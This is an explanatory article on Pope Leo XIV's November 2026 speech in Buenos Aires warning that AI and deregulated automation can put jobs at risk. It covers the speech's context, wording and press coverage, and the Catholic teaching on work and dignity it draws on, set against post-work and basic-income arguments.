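# Pope Leo XIV's warning in Argentina about AI, jobs and the dignity of workers (November 2026)

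## The Pope, the visit and the setting of the speech

Pope Leo XIV visited Argentina from 8 to 11 November 2026, the first pope to do so since 1987. On 9 November he spoke at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina (UCA) in Buenos Aires. His audience included workers, employers, trade unionists and members of popular movements, which are organisations of poor and informal workers such as waste pickers, small farmers and shanty-town residents. The speech was about work in general, with one part on artificial intelligence (AI). Leo warned that AI and unregulated automation can put many jobs at risk, and said that technology must be subject to ethics. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who received him, wants little regulation of AI and has proposed a legal form for companies run by AI systems.

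### Leo XIV and his name

Robert Francis Prevost, born in Chicago in 1955, is the first pope from the United States. He studied at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, became a priest of the Augustinian order in 1982 and led the order worldwide from 2001 to 2013. He spent close to twenty years in Peru as a missionary and then eight as bishop of Chiclayo, a city in the north, according to the Spanish news agency EFE in El Pregonero's *Viaje apostólico del Papa a Uruguay, Argentina y Perú será en noviembre* (2026). He took Peruvian nationality in 2015. Pope Francis called him to Rome in 2023 to run the Vatican department for bishops, and the cardinals elected him pope on 8 May 2025, seventeen days after Francis died.

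A new pope picks his own name, and the choice usually signals which predecessor he means to follow. Two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that he had several reasons for his choice. The main one, as quoted in Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025), was that Leo XIII had "addressed the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution". Leo XIII did so in *Rerum novarum*, an 1891 letter on the condition of the working classes. *Pope Leo* (2025), from the US bishops' conference, reports that the new pope also spoke of "another industrial revolution" and of developments in AI that raise new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. The link between AI and work was therefore part of how he presented his papacy from its first week, eighteen months before he reached Buenos Aires.

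### Encyclicals, social teaching and the weight of a speech

*Rerum novarum* was an encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church. It is usually considered the start of Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and church documents on economic and political life. Later popes added to that body, often timing their letters to the anniversaries of *Rerum novarum*. Pius XI issued *Quadragesimo anno* for the fortieth anniversary. John Paul II issued *Laborem exercens*, on human work, for the ninetieth and *Centesimus annus* for the hundredth.

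Leo XIV kept up the custom with his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, which the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) identifies as the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later. *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026), from Villanova University, which Leo attended, puts it at 42,000 words in five chapters. Like other modern encyclicals, it is cited by paragraph number. Its scope is wider than computing. In paragraph 84, for instance, Leo writes that nothing counts as progress if it makes some people better off by degrading ecosystems or pushing the costs onto more vulnerable communities. The encyclical discusses work later, and in Buenos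 Aires Leo referred to paragraph 150 when he said that the Church's view of work holds even as the structure of work changes.

A speech on a foreign journey has less authority than an encyclical. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, taught Catholics to judge how seriously a pope means a statement by the kind of document it appears in, how often he repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking. By the first test, an address to one audience in a university auditorium counts for much less than a letter to the whole Church. But Leo relied heavily on documents of higher rank in the UCA speech. Leo XIV (2026), in *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*, the Vatican's text of the address, cited *Laborem exercens*, Francis's encyclical on ecology *Laudato si'* and two passages of *Magnifica humanitas* in the first three paragraphs. A Catholic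 who disagrees with the speech where it restates those letters is also disagreeing with the letters.

Leo's warning combines a principle with a forecast. The principle that every person has worth, whatever they produce or earn, is part of Catholic doctrine, and Leo called it the first and most fundamental principle of the Church's social teaching. The forecast that automation can put many jobs at risk is a judgement about facts. In a 1990 instruction on the work of theologians, the Vatican's doctrinal office accepted that church statements which mix principles with changeable circumstances have sometimes had deficiencies. Catholics therefore have more room to question the forecast than the principle, and economists can test the forecast like any other.

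### The journey

Leo visited Uruguay, Argentina and Peru from 6 to 17 November. It was his first trip to South America as pope and the longest of his papacy up to then, one day longer than his African tour in April. El Catolicismo's *Datos sobre el viaje del Papa León XIV*, which takes its facts from the Vatican's news service, lists nine Masses, twelve flights and two helicopter trips.

| Dates (November 2026) | Country | Cities |
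| --- | --- | --- |
| 6–8 | Uruguay | Montevideo, Paysandú, Florida |
| 8–11 | Argentina | Buenos Aires, Córdoba, Luján |
| 11–17 | Peru | Lima, Chiclayo, Cuzco, Pucallpa |

For some weeks it was uncertain whether Pope Leo would make the trip. *Pope Leo has lung cancer, but surgery to remove growth is successful* (Kenny, 2026) reported that surgeons in Rome had removed the lower lobe of the 71-year-old Pope's right lung on 13 October, 24 days before he was due to leave. His doctors still let him travel, on a schedule that *Pope Leo cleared to make his trip to South America* (CBS News, 2026) called particularly gruelling.

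The Holy See's programme, *Viaggio Apostolico del Santo Padre in Uruguay, Argentina e Perù* (2026), scheduled Leo to say Mass in Florida, Uruguay, on the morning of 8 November and land at the Buenos Aires city airport at half past four that afternoon. Milei met him there. On 9 November Leo said Mass in Palermo, a district of the capital, and went to the UCA a few hours later. On 10 November he was in Córdoba, where a photograph in El Pregonero's *León XIV* (2026) shows him celebrating Mass in the grounds of the military aviation school.

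The crowds were very large, but the exact numbers are unreliable. Local authorities put attendance at the Palermo Mass at about 2.5 million, according to a PAP (Polish news agency) report in Nasz Dziennik's *Argentyna* (2026). In *León XIV, en la Argentina* (2026), published by the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación, the journalist Ricardo Rivas gives a total of close to seven million for the whole Argentine stay, including people who lined the streets. That would be roughly one Argentine in seven. Rivas names no source for the total, which probably counts some people more than once because it covers several days and places.

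Before this visit, no pope had been to Argentina since 1987, although for twelve of those years the pope was an Argentine. John Paul II went twice, first in June 1982, during the war with Britain over the Falkland Islands (the Malvinas, to Argentines), and again in April 1987, when he toured ten cities and attended a World Youth Day. Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, made only two journeys to Latin America, neither of them to Argentina. His successor, Francis, was born Jorge Mario Bergoglio in Buenos Aires and was archbishop of the city until his election in 2013. As pope, he travelled to Brazil, Bolivia, Paraguay, Chile, Peru and several other countries in the region, but never to Argentina.

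The Vatican gave no single official reason why Francis never visited Argentina as pope. He said in interviews that he wanted to go, and that a plan for late 2017 fell through because it clashed with elections in Chile, which was to be part of the same trip, but that explains only one of his twelve years as pope. Many Argentine commentators thought he stayed away because the country's two main political camps had argued since 2013 over which of them he favoured, and any visit would have looked like support for the government of the day. This seems plausible, but it is an inference about his motives. Leo had much less history in Argentina. His best-known earlier link with Francis in Buenos Aires is a Mass on 28 August 2004, which Francis, then Archbishop Bergoglio, led in an Augustinian parish, with Leo, then Robert Prevost, among the other priests at the altar.

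### Milei's government

Milei, an economist who describes himself as an anarcho-capitalist, took office in December 2023 with a programme of deregulation, privatisation and a much smaller state. He halved the number of ministries, and in his first full year he cut public spending by more than a quarter in real terms and produced the first full-year budget surplus in more than a decade. Inflation fell steeply from over 200 per cent a year. Before he ran for president, Milei had called Pope Francis the representative of the evil one on earth, largely because Francis defended social justice. He later apologised, embraced Francis at the Vatican in February 2024 and attended his funeral the following year.

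Employment was a sensitive subject in Argentina when Leo arrived. Rivas, drawing on the state's social security records, writes that the country lost 13,600 salaried jobs in August 2026 alone and 386,200 since November 2023, the month before Milei took office. A higher figure was circulating on the day of the speech. Correo's *Privar a una persona del trabajo es herir su dignidad* (2026) set the Pope's words beside a report by CEPA, an Argentine research centre critical of the government, which counted 465,811 registered private-sector jobs lost under Milei. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the larger covers only private employment while the smaller includes public and domestic workers, but both show losses of roughly the same scale. Neither isolates jobs lost to AI, and a recession, spending cuts and cheaper imports would be enough to cause such losses without it.

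Registered jobs are also only part of Argentina's employment. Rivas puts informal work, which is paid work without registration, social insurance or the protection of labour law, at 45 per cent. Citing unnamed Vatican officials and three Argentine bishops, he also reports that Leo asked before leaving how Argentina was doing, and that his closest aides answered with the words uncertainty, unease and anger. The same people told Rivas that the Pope had received several reports on the country, including some opinion polls. Anonymous sources are weak evidence for the details, but such a briefing would be normal before a papal journey.

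### The meeting at the UCA

The Justice and Peace Commission of the Argentine bishops' conference organised the meeting, officially called "Encounter with the world of work". According to Perfil's *Empleo, salarios y dignidad* (2026), its stated purpose was to bring together people from different sides of working life and get concrete commitments from them based on the Pope's message. In *Papa León XIV en Argentina*, written for a Mendoza newspaper, de la Rosa put the audience at about 1,000 representatives of the world of work.

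The audience included representatives of the CGT, Argentina's main trade union confederation, as well as business associations, social movements and the Mesa de Enlace, the joint body of the large farmers' organisations. These groups often oppose each other in strikes and tax disputes, and seldom attend the same speech. Leo greeted the workers, employers, unionists, popular movements and the university's own teachers in turn. Lejtman (2026), in *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA*, read the address as a set of demands on this audience, including investment with social responsibility and protection for people shut out of formal employment.

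Dante Braida, the bishop of La Rioja and head of the bishops' commission for social ministry, opened the meeting and told the Pope to feel at home. Five people then described their working lives. Juan Martín Allende, a businessman, spoke first, about the difficulties of running a productive firm. Sabrina Sapone, a union delegate from the industrial city of Avellaneda, on the southern edge of the capital, spoke next. She described the uncertainty workers face each day and defended the role of unions against injustice. "We do not live to work," she said, adding that people work to live with dignity.

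Perfil considered Verónica San Martín's testimony one of the most moving. She is a *cartonera*, one of many Argentines who make a living collecting cardboard and other recyclable waste from the streets, and she leads a cooperative of more than 200 such workers in and around La Plata. Reading from a letter, she told the Pope that the authorities often treat *cartoneros* as criminals and seize their carts and tools. "We are not rubbish: we are workers," she said. Her cooperative also takes in people recovering from addiction or just out of prison, whom few registered employers would hire.

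Soledad Cuellar came from a community of the Ava Guaraní, an indigenous people of the north, at Pichanal in Salta province. She supports people through addiction. She said a job means earning one's bread and knowing that one is capable and has something to give. The last speaker, Magalí Jojot, a teacher from Paraná in Entre Ríos province, asked how the economic system could serve people and give workers social recognition.

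In Perfil's account, none of the five mentioned AI, and the Pope brought up algorithms and automation. The five spoke of insecure jobs, police harassment, addiction and the wish for recognition. At least two came from parts of the economy where the immediate threat to a livelihood is having a cart confiscated or having no employer.

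## What Leo said about AI in Buenos Aires

Leo spoke after the five testimonies, for a little over fifteen minutes, and the audience interrupted him several times with applause. His passage on AI is two sentences long, 60 words in Spanish, or roughly a thirtieth of the speech. Kathpress' *Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer* (2026), from the Austrian Catholic news agency, describes the address as a statement of principle on the Church's social teaching about work. Leo mentioned AI as one of several threats to work, after arguing at some length why such threats matter.

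### From creation to unemployment

Leo began with music, which had been part of the meeting. He said that music lifts the soul above everyday life, and that work similarly invites people to collaborate with God. He quoted John Paul II's idea that people who work share in the Creator's activity and, within their abilities, carry it further. For Leo, this means work is not "an instrument of conflict" but a way for everyone to help build society. He was also making a practical request for cooperation, since union leaders and employers' associations were both in the hall.

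Leo then criticized how economies treat workers. In the Spanish text printed in Perfil's *El discurso completo del Papa ante empresarios* (2026), he said that where the rule of a few is the law, work becomes exploitation and workers count only for their efficiency. He also said that technical development must respect the rhythms of nature and the limits of ecosystems, and he mentioned "profound changes in the structure of work". A listener could have thought of AI at this point, but Leo had not yet named it.

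He then said that every job is done by a person who puts their whole potential into it, and that the job should help that person develop fully. He concluded that the economy must serve the person, and not the person the economy, which was the line most newspapers quoted. Leo XIV conceded that this "may seem theoretical" but said it had been central to the Church's social thought since Leo XIII. According to Diario Lateral's *León XIV y una defensa encendida de la doctrina social* (2026), he credited Leo XIII with trying to balance economic principles, the outlook of employers and the needs of workers and their families.

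He continued that unemployment is therefore "an authentic drama" for whoever suffers it. (In Spanish, *drama* often means a grave misfortune.) Depriving someone of work denies them more than an income, he said. It seriously wounds their dignity, takes away their ability to contribute to society, pushes them into exclusion and weakens the bonds that hold a society together. If that is right, money alone cannot make up for the loss of a job. This explains why Leo could go on to treat a risk to jobs as a risk to human development.

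### Where the AI passage comes, and what followed it

According to Kathpress, Leo spoke briefly about private property just before he discussed AI. He said the Church defends the right to own property, but that owners also have social obligations. Right after the passage on AI, he called governments' commitment to stable policies, full employment and social inclusion indispensable.

Press accounts give the rest in different orders. El Pregonero, which carries a report by the Vatican's own news service, goes from business to unions, then popular movements, then subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should support smaller ones and not absorb what those can do themselves. Kathpress puts subsidiarity first, followed by the movements, business and the unions. Leo's wording suggests that Kathpress is right, at least about subsidiarity, because he called the popular movements living expressions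 of "this active subsidiarity", and "this" makes little sense unless he had already explained the principle. El Destape's *Las diez frases mas fuertes del discurso del Papa León XIV* (2026) prints the AI passage near the end, after the movements, but it is a selection of strong quotations and is out of sequence elsewhere too.

In these later parts Leo asked employers not to make profit their only measure of success. He gave them the example of Enrique Shaw, an Argentine Catholic businessman who died in 1962 and whom the Church may beatify. He asked unions to speak for people in insecure and informal jobs. He praised waste pickers, small farmers and artisans for organising themselves. He also mentioned work that usually goes unnoticed, such as housework, unpaid childcare in poor neighbourhoods and long days in the fields.

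Near the end he appealed to Argentines for a "social friendship" that "overcomes polarisation" and for peace built on justice and dialogue, at home and between countries. He closed by asking his audience to defend human dignity, promote the common good, recognise that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, and practise solidarity and subsidiarity. This list covers the main principles of Catholic social teaching and does not mention AI. The audience gave him a standing ovation and a poncho with the papal coat of arms.

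### The two sentences on AI

Leo first warned that the challenges of AI and of *automatización desregulada* "can put so many jobs at risk" and become "a real threat" to integral human development, a Catholic term for the growth of the whole person, including their social and spiritual life. He then said that technique, meaning technology in a broad sense, must always be subordinate to ethics, and that the algorithm cannot replace human discernment or "the intrinsic value of the worker's presence and effort".

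Leo used the verb *pueden* ("can") and warned only that jobs could be "at risk", not that AI will destroy them. He gave no number or date, and did not say whether new jobs will make up for lost ones. His warning would hold even if AI created as many jobs as it removed, since the new jobs might go to other people in other places. This caution makes the warning easy to defend, but a government can learn very little from it about how large a problem to prepare for.

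The adjective *desregulada* most naturally describes only automation, not AI. It is singular and directly follows *automatización*, whereas a Spanish speaker would normally use the plural, *desreguladas*, to describe both. Spanish sometimes lets an adjective agree with only the nearest of two nouns, so it could still describe both. But Leo's text repeats *de la* before "automation", which separates the two nouns and favors the narrower reading. On that reading, he was worried about AI as such, or at least about the challenges it brings, and about automation in particular when rules do not restrain it.

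*Desregulada* is also closer to "deregulated" than to "unregulated", since it suggests that someone has removed rules and not only that rules are missing. English versions of the sentence use "unregulated" and so lose much of the word's political force in Argentina.

Leo's statement that technology must be subordinate to ethics implies that people may keep using it under certain conditions, which he did not spell out at the UCA. He had already written in paragraph 4 of the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) that technology is not in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity".

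The claim about the algorithm is harder to interpret because *no puede sustituir* can mean two things. It may mean that an algorithm is unable to replace human discernment, or that it must not, however capable it becomes. In Catholic usage, discernment is the weighing of a particular case by a person who answers for the decision. Better software could disprove the first claim, but not the second. Kathpress's German version uses *darf*, which gives the meaning "must not". The clause just before the claim, on what technology "must always" be, also supports that reading, so the prohibition is probably at least part of what Leo meant. The German version also translates "discernment" as "decisions", which is narrower because a program can produce a decision without anyone having weighed the case.

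*Presencialidad*, an unusual word in a papal speech, means being physically present. Spanish speakers mostly use it to contrast in-person work or teaching with the remote kind. Leo was saying that the presence and effort of a nurse, a teacher or a shop worker have value in themselves, apart from what the worker produces. This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that people have dignity. Many employers have replaced cashiers with machines, and Leo must mean that something of value is lost when they do, even if customers get the same groceries at the same speed.

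### The post on X

Leo's X account also posted the warning during the visit. The Sentinel, a newspaper in the Indian state of Assam, quotes the post's English text at greatest length in *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against AI's Threat to Jobs and Human Dignity* (2026). The post follows the speech closely, with a few changes.

| Part of the passage | Speech (translated from Spanish) | Post on X (English) |
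| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the danger | "the challenges of artificial intelligence and of deregulated automation" | "The challenges posed by #ArtificialIntelligence and unregulated automation" |
| What it can do | put "so many jobs" at risk | put "countless jobs" at risk |
| Rule for technology | technique "must always be subordinate to ethics" | "Technology must always be subject to ethics" |
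| What an algorithm cannot replace | human discernment, or "the intrinsic value of the worker's presence and effort" | "human discernment or a worker's value" |

The only large difference is in the last row. The post omits the worker's presence and effort and keeps only the worker's value. That is easier to agree with, because a person's worth is not a task and it is hard to see how a program could take it over. The speech makes the more debatable claim that the worker's presence and effort have value in themselves. The cut was probably made for space, since the English post, as The Sentinel prints it, is exactly 280 characters, the standard limit on X.

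The Sentinel joins this text to a sentence on access to work with the word "adding", as if Leo had said the two together. The second sentence was probably a separate post, since the AI text fills a standard post by itself. Like the AI text, it differs slightly from the speech. In the version in Lejtman's headline, access to work for all "must continue to be" a priority objective of public policy, which implies that it already is one. In the post, it simply "must be a high priority".

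Another post left out praise that mattered more to employers. At the UCA, before criticising the focus on profit, Leo called business a noble task, provided that it respects the social function of property and capital. The post, as reported by The Sentinel, starts with his criticism that a business that makes profit its sole criterion of success "becomes dehumanised".

### How the press changed the wording

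The AI passage received more attention in some foreign coverage than in Argentina's political pages. Moreno's report on the speech, *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social* (2026), ran in the politics section of the Argentine newspaper La Nación and does not mention AI in its headline or summary. The paper's technology section took up the subject only the next day, in *Qué dijo el Papa León XIV sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), which quotes the sentence on the algorithm in full under the headline. AI is in the headlines of two Indian reports, The Sentinel's and Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity* (2026), and of *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026), in the Peruvian business daily Gestión. Another Peruvian paper, Correo, took its headline from the passage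 on unemployment. With so few articles there may be no general pattern, but the Indian headlines are easy to explain, because both reports worked from the posts on X, and a reader of a post on AI could not tell that most of the speech was about something else.

Several reports also made the warning broader or firmer than it was:

- Gestión moved the adjective in its headline, so that the Pope appeared to warn about "deregulated artificial intelligence". Automation dropped out.
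- Open Magazine made the same move in English and also lost the "can": in its headline unregulated AI "puts" jobs at risk. The article itself has "could".
- The Sentinel wrote that unchecked technology "threatens millions of livelihoods". None of the posts it quotes contains that figure. It also reported Leo as saying that mathematical models can never replicate human conscience, where his words were about algorithms and discernment.
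- El Pregonero left out "the challenges of" when it quoted the first sentence, so that AI itself became what puts jobs at risk.

The change in El Pregonero is small, but the paper also draws a connection that its quotations do not fully support. It says Leo asked public authorities to step in so that technological advances do not bring new forms of exclusion. In the passage it then quotes, he asks for stable policies that favour full employment and social inclusion, with the economy, the market and the state sharing in a just redistribution of opportunities, but he does not mention technology. The connection is reasonable because Leo turned to governments directly after discussing AI. Still, he was asking for an employment policy, which a government could pursue without passing any law on AI.

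Leo is also said to have stated during the visit that decisions about AI cannot be left to profit-driven companies or to the people who develop it. No such statement appears in his two sentences on AI, the posts reproduced by The Sentinel and Open Magazine, El Destape's quotations, or the accounts of the speech by Kathpress and El Pregonero. The closest passage is his warning against profit as the sole criterion of success. In the post on X, he followed it with a call for business leaders to overturn a "technocratic mentality", a phrase readers could easily connect with AI companies. But he was talking about how any firm judges itself, and his remedy was ethical investment by business leaders, which leaves the decisions with them. The claim may be a fair summary of what Leo thinks, but attributing it to him would require another source.

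### Whether he was speaking to Milei

Open Magazine wrote that Leo's remarks were "directed at President Javier Milei and Argentina's political leadership". The Sentinel, using a report from the Indian news agency ANI, said he had issued "a strong caution" to the same people. Little in the text supports this. Apart from the groups in the hall, Leo greeted only the archbishop of Buenos Aires and the bishop in charge of social ministry, and nobody from the government. He does not name Milei in the opening part of the Vatican's text, or in anything El Destape, Kathpress and El Pregonero quote him as saying at the UCA.

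In those sources, Leo does not name any other politician either, or any law, AI company or AI product. Nor does he give a figure for jobs lost or threatened, or say which occupations he has in mind. Correo printed CEPA's count of lost jobs beside the speech, but it was not part of the speech. The people he named were earlier popes and Enrique Shaw.

The evidence is stronger that Leo was criticising Milei's policies without addressing Milei. The day before, he had told government and church representatives, with Milei present, that the economy must serve people and not the reverse. Kathpress reports that the remark started a controversy in Argentina. He repeated it at the UCA, to loud applause. The word *desregulada* was pointed, because deregulation is a declared aim of the Argentine government and has had its own ministry since 2024. Diario Lateral, which is critical of Milei, wrote that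 the Pope had "again marked his differences" with the government. Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) was more careful, and drew its own, fair contrast between the principles in the speech and much of the government's economic direction.

Even so, parts of the speech would have suited Milei. Leo said that the state does not have to do everything, that entrepreneurs often risk their own wealth to create jobs, and that the popular movements do not wait passively for state aid. The sentence he repeated from Sunday was also about the economy in general. None of these reports describes him raising AI at the event Milei attended.

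## Why the Church ties work to human dignity

Leo said that depriving a person of work gravely wounds their dignity (*herir gravemente su dignidad* in the Spanish that El Pregonero prints). He only sketched the argument for this claim at the UCA, and most of it is much older than AI. He had already raised the subject with Argentine employers in November 2025, when he wrote to a conference of the country's largest manufacturers' association that the dignity of workers "continues, all too often, to be violated" (Sunday Examiner, *People before profits, pope says*, 2025).

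### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every person has worth simply by being a person, whatever they produce or earn.
2. Work expresses the person who does it and develops their abilities.
3. For most adults, work is also the main way to contribute to other people's lives and to belong to a society.
4. So someone who loses work against their will, and cannot find more, loses more than an income.

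These steps establish a serious harm, but the argument needs another premise to show that the harm wounds people's dignity. The premise, which Leo left unstated at the UCA, is that because people have worth, a society owes them a real chance to develop, contribute and belong. If it could give them that chance and does not, it treats them as worth less than they are. A critic could accept all four steps and still reject this premise by arguing that nobody owes anybody else a job.

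The claim that most people belong to a society through work is also a different kind of claim from the rest. It describes how societies are organised now, and it could stop being true. Much of the dispute with secular critics is about whether work should keep that role.

### Where the premises come from

The oldest of the texts, Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891), is mainly about wages. In it, Leo rejected the view, common at the time, that a wage is just if the employer and the worker both agreed to it. He wrote that labour is personal, because the strength a worker uses is their own, and necessary, because a poor person has no other way to stay alive. If labour were only personal, a worker could rightly accept any wage, or none. Since it is also necessary, someone who takes starvation pay for fear of something worse is "the victim of force and injustice", whatever the contract says. He concluded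 that the wage must at least support a frugal worker. Labour is more than a commodity in the sense that a hungry labourer cannot hold it back until the price improves, as a merchant can with wheat.

Two details of that letter matter for the argument about AI. Leo XIII's case for a living wage depends on workers having no other source of income. He also believed that work became compulsory only after the Fall, the first sin in the Book of Genesis, and that without it people would still have worked, out of "free choice" and delight. The founding text of Catholic social teaching therefore presents work itself as good and the compulsion to work as a misfortune.

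Ninety years later John Paul II (1981), in *Laborem exercens*, defined work as any human activity, manual or intellectual, "whatever its nature or circumstances". He distinguished its objective side, which is what the work consists of and produces, including the tools and technology, from its subjective side, which is the person who does it, someone "capable of deciding about himself". He held that work gets its dignity mainly from being done by a person. This applies to a street sweeper as much as to a surgeon, even though the objective value of their work is very different. Practical Distributism's *Catholic Social Doctrine St John Paul II Laborem Exercens* (2010), a Catholic blog post, applies this to pay, saying that a low market price for a task does not settle what the person doing it should receive.

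John Paul II derived the priority of labour over capital from the same distinction. Workers cause production. Capital, meaning machines, buildings and all other means of production, is an instrument that they use and that earlier workers made. The principle ranks people above things, but it does not determine how a court or a government should divide a particular firm's revenue between wages and profits.

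In *Laborem exercens*, John Paul II also called the growth of technology "advantageous and positive", on condition that the objective side of work does not get the upper hand over the subjective side. Software that replaces a clerk illustrates his concern. It may take over the entire objective side, checking the same claims and sending the same letters, but the subjective side stops because nobody is doing the work any more. A manager who compares output before and after will find nothing missing, but in John Paul II's view the manager has measured only the objective side of the work.

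Francis connected the argument more directly to automation in *Laudato si'* (2015), writing in paragraph 128 that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work and that financial help for the poor should always be provisional. Leo took up both points in *Magnifica humanitas*. He writes in paragraph 149 that work is "a normal path toward maturity, development and personal fulfilment" (Vatican English text), and that aid may be necessary in emergencies but cannot be the only response to poverty.

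Paragraph 150, which Leo cited in Buenos Aires, is more about the quality of work than about unemployment. Quoting an earlier Vatican document, he warns that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines, and can de-skill them, put them under automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. He turns to unemployment in the next two paragraphs, where he welcomes technology that relieves people of dangerous or repetitive work but says that protecting employment must remain "the general rule". Paragraph 154 is the closest parallel to his sentence at the UCA. He writes there that a technically advanced society that employs only a small part of its population exposes the rest to "forced inactivity", without responsibility or daily tasks, and becomes poorer in human terms as it grows richer. Later, he uses a list from the US bishops of what young people get from work besides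 pay, including an identity, friends and practical responsibilities.

An essay on the website Catholic Stand complains that Leo "retreats into the familiar grammar" of *Rerum novarum* and *Laborem exercens* when he discusses work. The criticism is fair to paragraphs 148 and 149, which a reader of the older letters could nearly have predicted. It is less fair to the end of paragraph 154. There Leo writes that where work shrinks or changes radically, "we must rethink the nature of work and its connection to citizenship". He seems to allow for a future in which jobs no longer tie most people to their society, and his predecessors' formulas give little guidance for that.

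### If dignity is inborn, how can job loss wound it?

In paragraph 51 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo describes as "particularly insidious" the idea that people must earn or justify their own worth. If everyone has worth regardless of what they produce, and nothing can take away their dignity, it seems that losing a job cannot take it away.

His answer, in paragraph 52, is that people use the word in four ways:

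- **Moral dignity** is about how a person directs their choices and actions.
- **Social dignity** is about a person's living conditions and the respect that society actually shows them.
- **Existential dignity** is about how a person perceives their own worth and the value of their life.
- **Ontological dignity** is the worth that everyone has simply by existing.

Leo says no failure, humiliation or exclusion can reduce ontological dignity, while other kinds of dignity can rise or fall. Losing a job can lower someone's social and existential dignity, so the UCA sentence does not contradict the doctrine.

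A sceptic will suspect that this answer relies on the two meanings of "dignity". The word is powerful because it suggests something inviolable, which no government may weigh against growth or lower prices. But the kinds of dignity that unemployment damages are not inviolable. Illness and divorce damage them too, and societies routinely accept some of this damage in exchange for other benefits. If Leo means only that unemployment makes people poorer, less respected and less sure of themselves, he could say so without using a word that seems to rule out any trade-off.

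The best reply is that the kinds of dignity are connected. A guard who humiliates a prisoner does not reduce the prisoner's worth, but that worth is why the humiliation is wrong. Similarly, a society can offend against people's inborn dignity by letting their living conditions and self-respect collapse when it could have prevented this. This makes the doctrine consistent, but it also narrows what Leo can claim. If a bakery closes because its customers have moved away, the bakers may suffer badly, yet nobody has treated them as worth less than they are. His verb at the UCA, *privar* (to deprive), suits cases where an employer or a policy keeps people out of work better than cases of bad luck. Job losses from AI could be of either kind. Leo distinguishes the two partly by motive when he writes in paragraph 152 that greater profits cannot justify choices that "systematically sacrifice jobs".

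Popes have sometimes described dignity less carefully. Francis told an Argentine business meeting in 2021 that "it is work that gives dignity", according to Exaudi's *Pope Francis* (2021). Taken literally, this is the view that Leo now calls insidious, since it implies that a person who never worked has no dignity. But Francis added that people without work "feel that something is missing", so he probably meant existential dignity. Leo also spoke loosely when he told a conference on AI in December 2025 that "our dignity lies in our ability to reflect, choose freely, love unconditionally" and form real relationships, according to the Catholic Review. A newborn or a person with advanced dementia cannot do all of these things. Five months later, Leo wrote in his encyclical that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities.

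### People without jobs, and people in bad ones

Parents at home and people who look after a disabled relative have no employer, but few would say that their dignity has suffered a grave wound. John Paul II's definition of work accounts for them because it covers any human activity, including care. Leo also treated care as work at the UCA when he praised housework and unpaid childcare.

If unpaid care is work in the full sense, as this solution holds, then a person who loses a job and starts caring for a parent has lost a wage, and perhaps some colleagues and status, but not work. This broad definition makes it believable that everyone needs work, but it no longer ties that need to employment. If the Church instead means paid jobs, unemployment is clearly a loss, but the definition implies that carers are missing something essential. Leo moves between the two meanings. His claim at the UCA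 that losing work cancels (*anular*) a person's capacity to contribute is an exaggeration on the broad definition, because jobless people raise children, repair their neighbours' roofs and run football clubs.

Retired people are less of a problem for the argument. Most have contributed for decades, and their societies recognise retirement as an honourable stage of life. Few wanted to work until they died. But their case suggests that unemployment hurts partly because it comes at an age when other people expect one to work.

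For people too ill or disabled to work, the Church relies on the premise that human worth is inborn. John Paul II also argued that disabled people should have work suited to their capacities and not be excluded for the convenience of the able-bodied. But some people cannot do any work, even on his broad definition. Leo's word "normal" in paragraph 149 allows for them, since a normal path is not the only one. They can develop through friendship, prayer or simply being loved. A critic can then ask why those paths should be second best for everybody else.

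Degrading jobs test the premise that work develops the person. A worker who spends ten hours a day following instructions from a headset may come home less capable than before. Popes have recognised this since Leo XIII, who condemned labour so excessive that it would "stupefy their minds and wear out their bodies". Paragraph 150 of *Magnifica humanitas* is a modern version of the same complaint. So the Church does not claim that any job is better than none. Abel (2026), in *Definiciones de León XIV sobre el trabajo, la justicia social*, quotes Leo XIV as saying that the most important help for a poor person is to enable them to have a *good* job.

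Some jobs also contribute little to anyone. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that many office workers privately believe their jobs are pointless. Later European surveys found that only about one worker in twenty thought their work was not useful, far fewer than Graeber had supposed. When those workers lose their jobs, they lose an income and a routine, but not a way of contributing to others.

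### The case for income without work

Post-work thinkers, who want paid work to have a much smaller place in life, accept that unemployment is miserable but blame the way societies treat it. Bertrand Russell gave the classic example in his essay *In Praise of Idleness* (1932). An invention lets pin makers produce twice as many pins in the same time, but the world already has enough pins. In a sensible world, Russell wrote, everyone in the trade would go from eight hours a day to four. Instead, half of them lose their jobs and the other half work as long as before. The invention could have given everyone more leisure, but because of its owners and the customs of the time, it left some people overworked and others destitute.

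Kathi Weeks, a political theorist, took this further in *The Problem with Work* (2011). She argued that political choices made work the main route to income, respect and membership of society, that people can reverse those choices, and that praise for the dignity of labour has often helped employers get more out of their staff. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid jobs are bad for the people who do them and that societies should welcome machines that take them over. He also worried, as Leo would, that the same technology might weaken people's ability to act and understand for themselves outside work.

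A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. Not all its supporters are post-work thinkers, and many expect most recipients to keep their jobs. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who made the best-known philosophical case for it in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), valued it because people who can live without a job can turn down a humiliating one. They can also look after children or start a business that may fail. Van Parijs defended paying it even to someone who prefers to surf all day, arguing that everyone has a claim to a share of the wealth that nobody now alive created.

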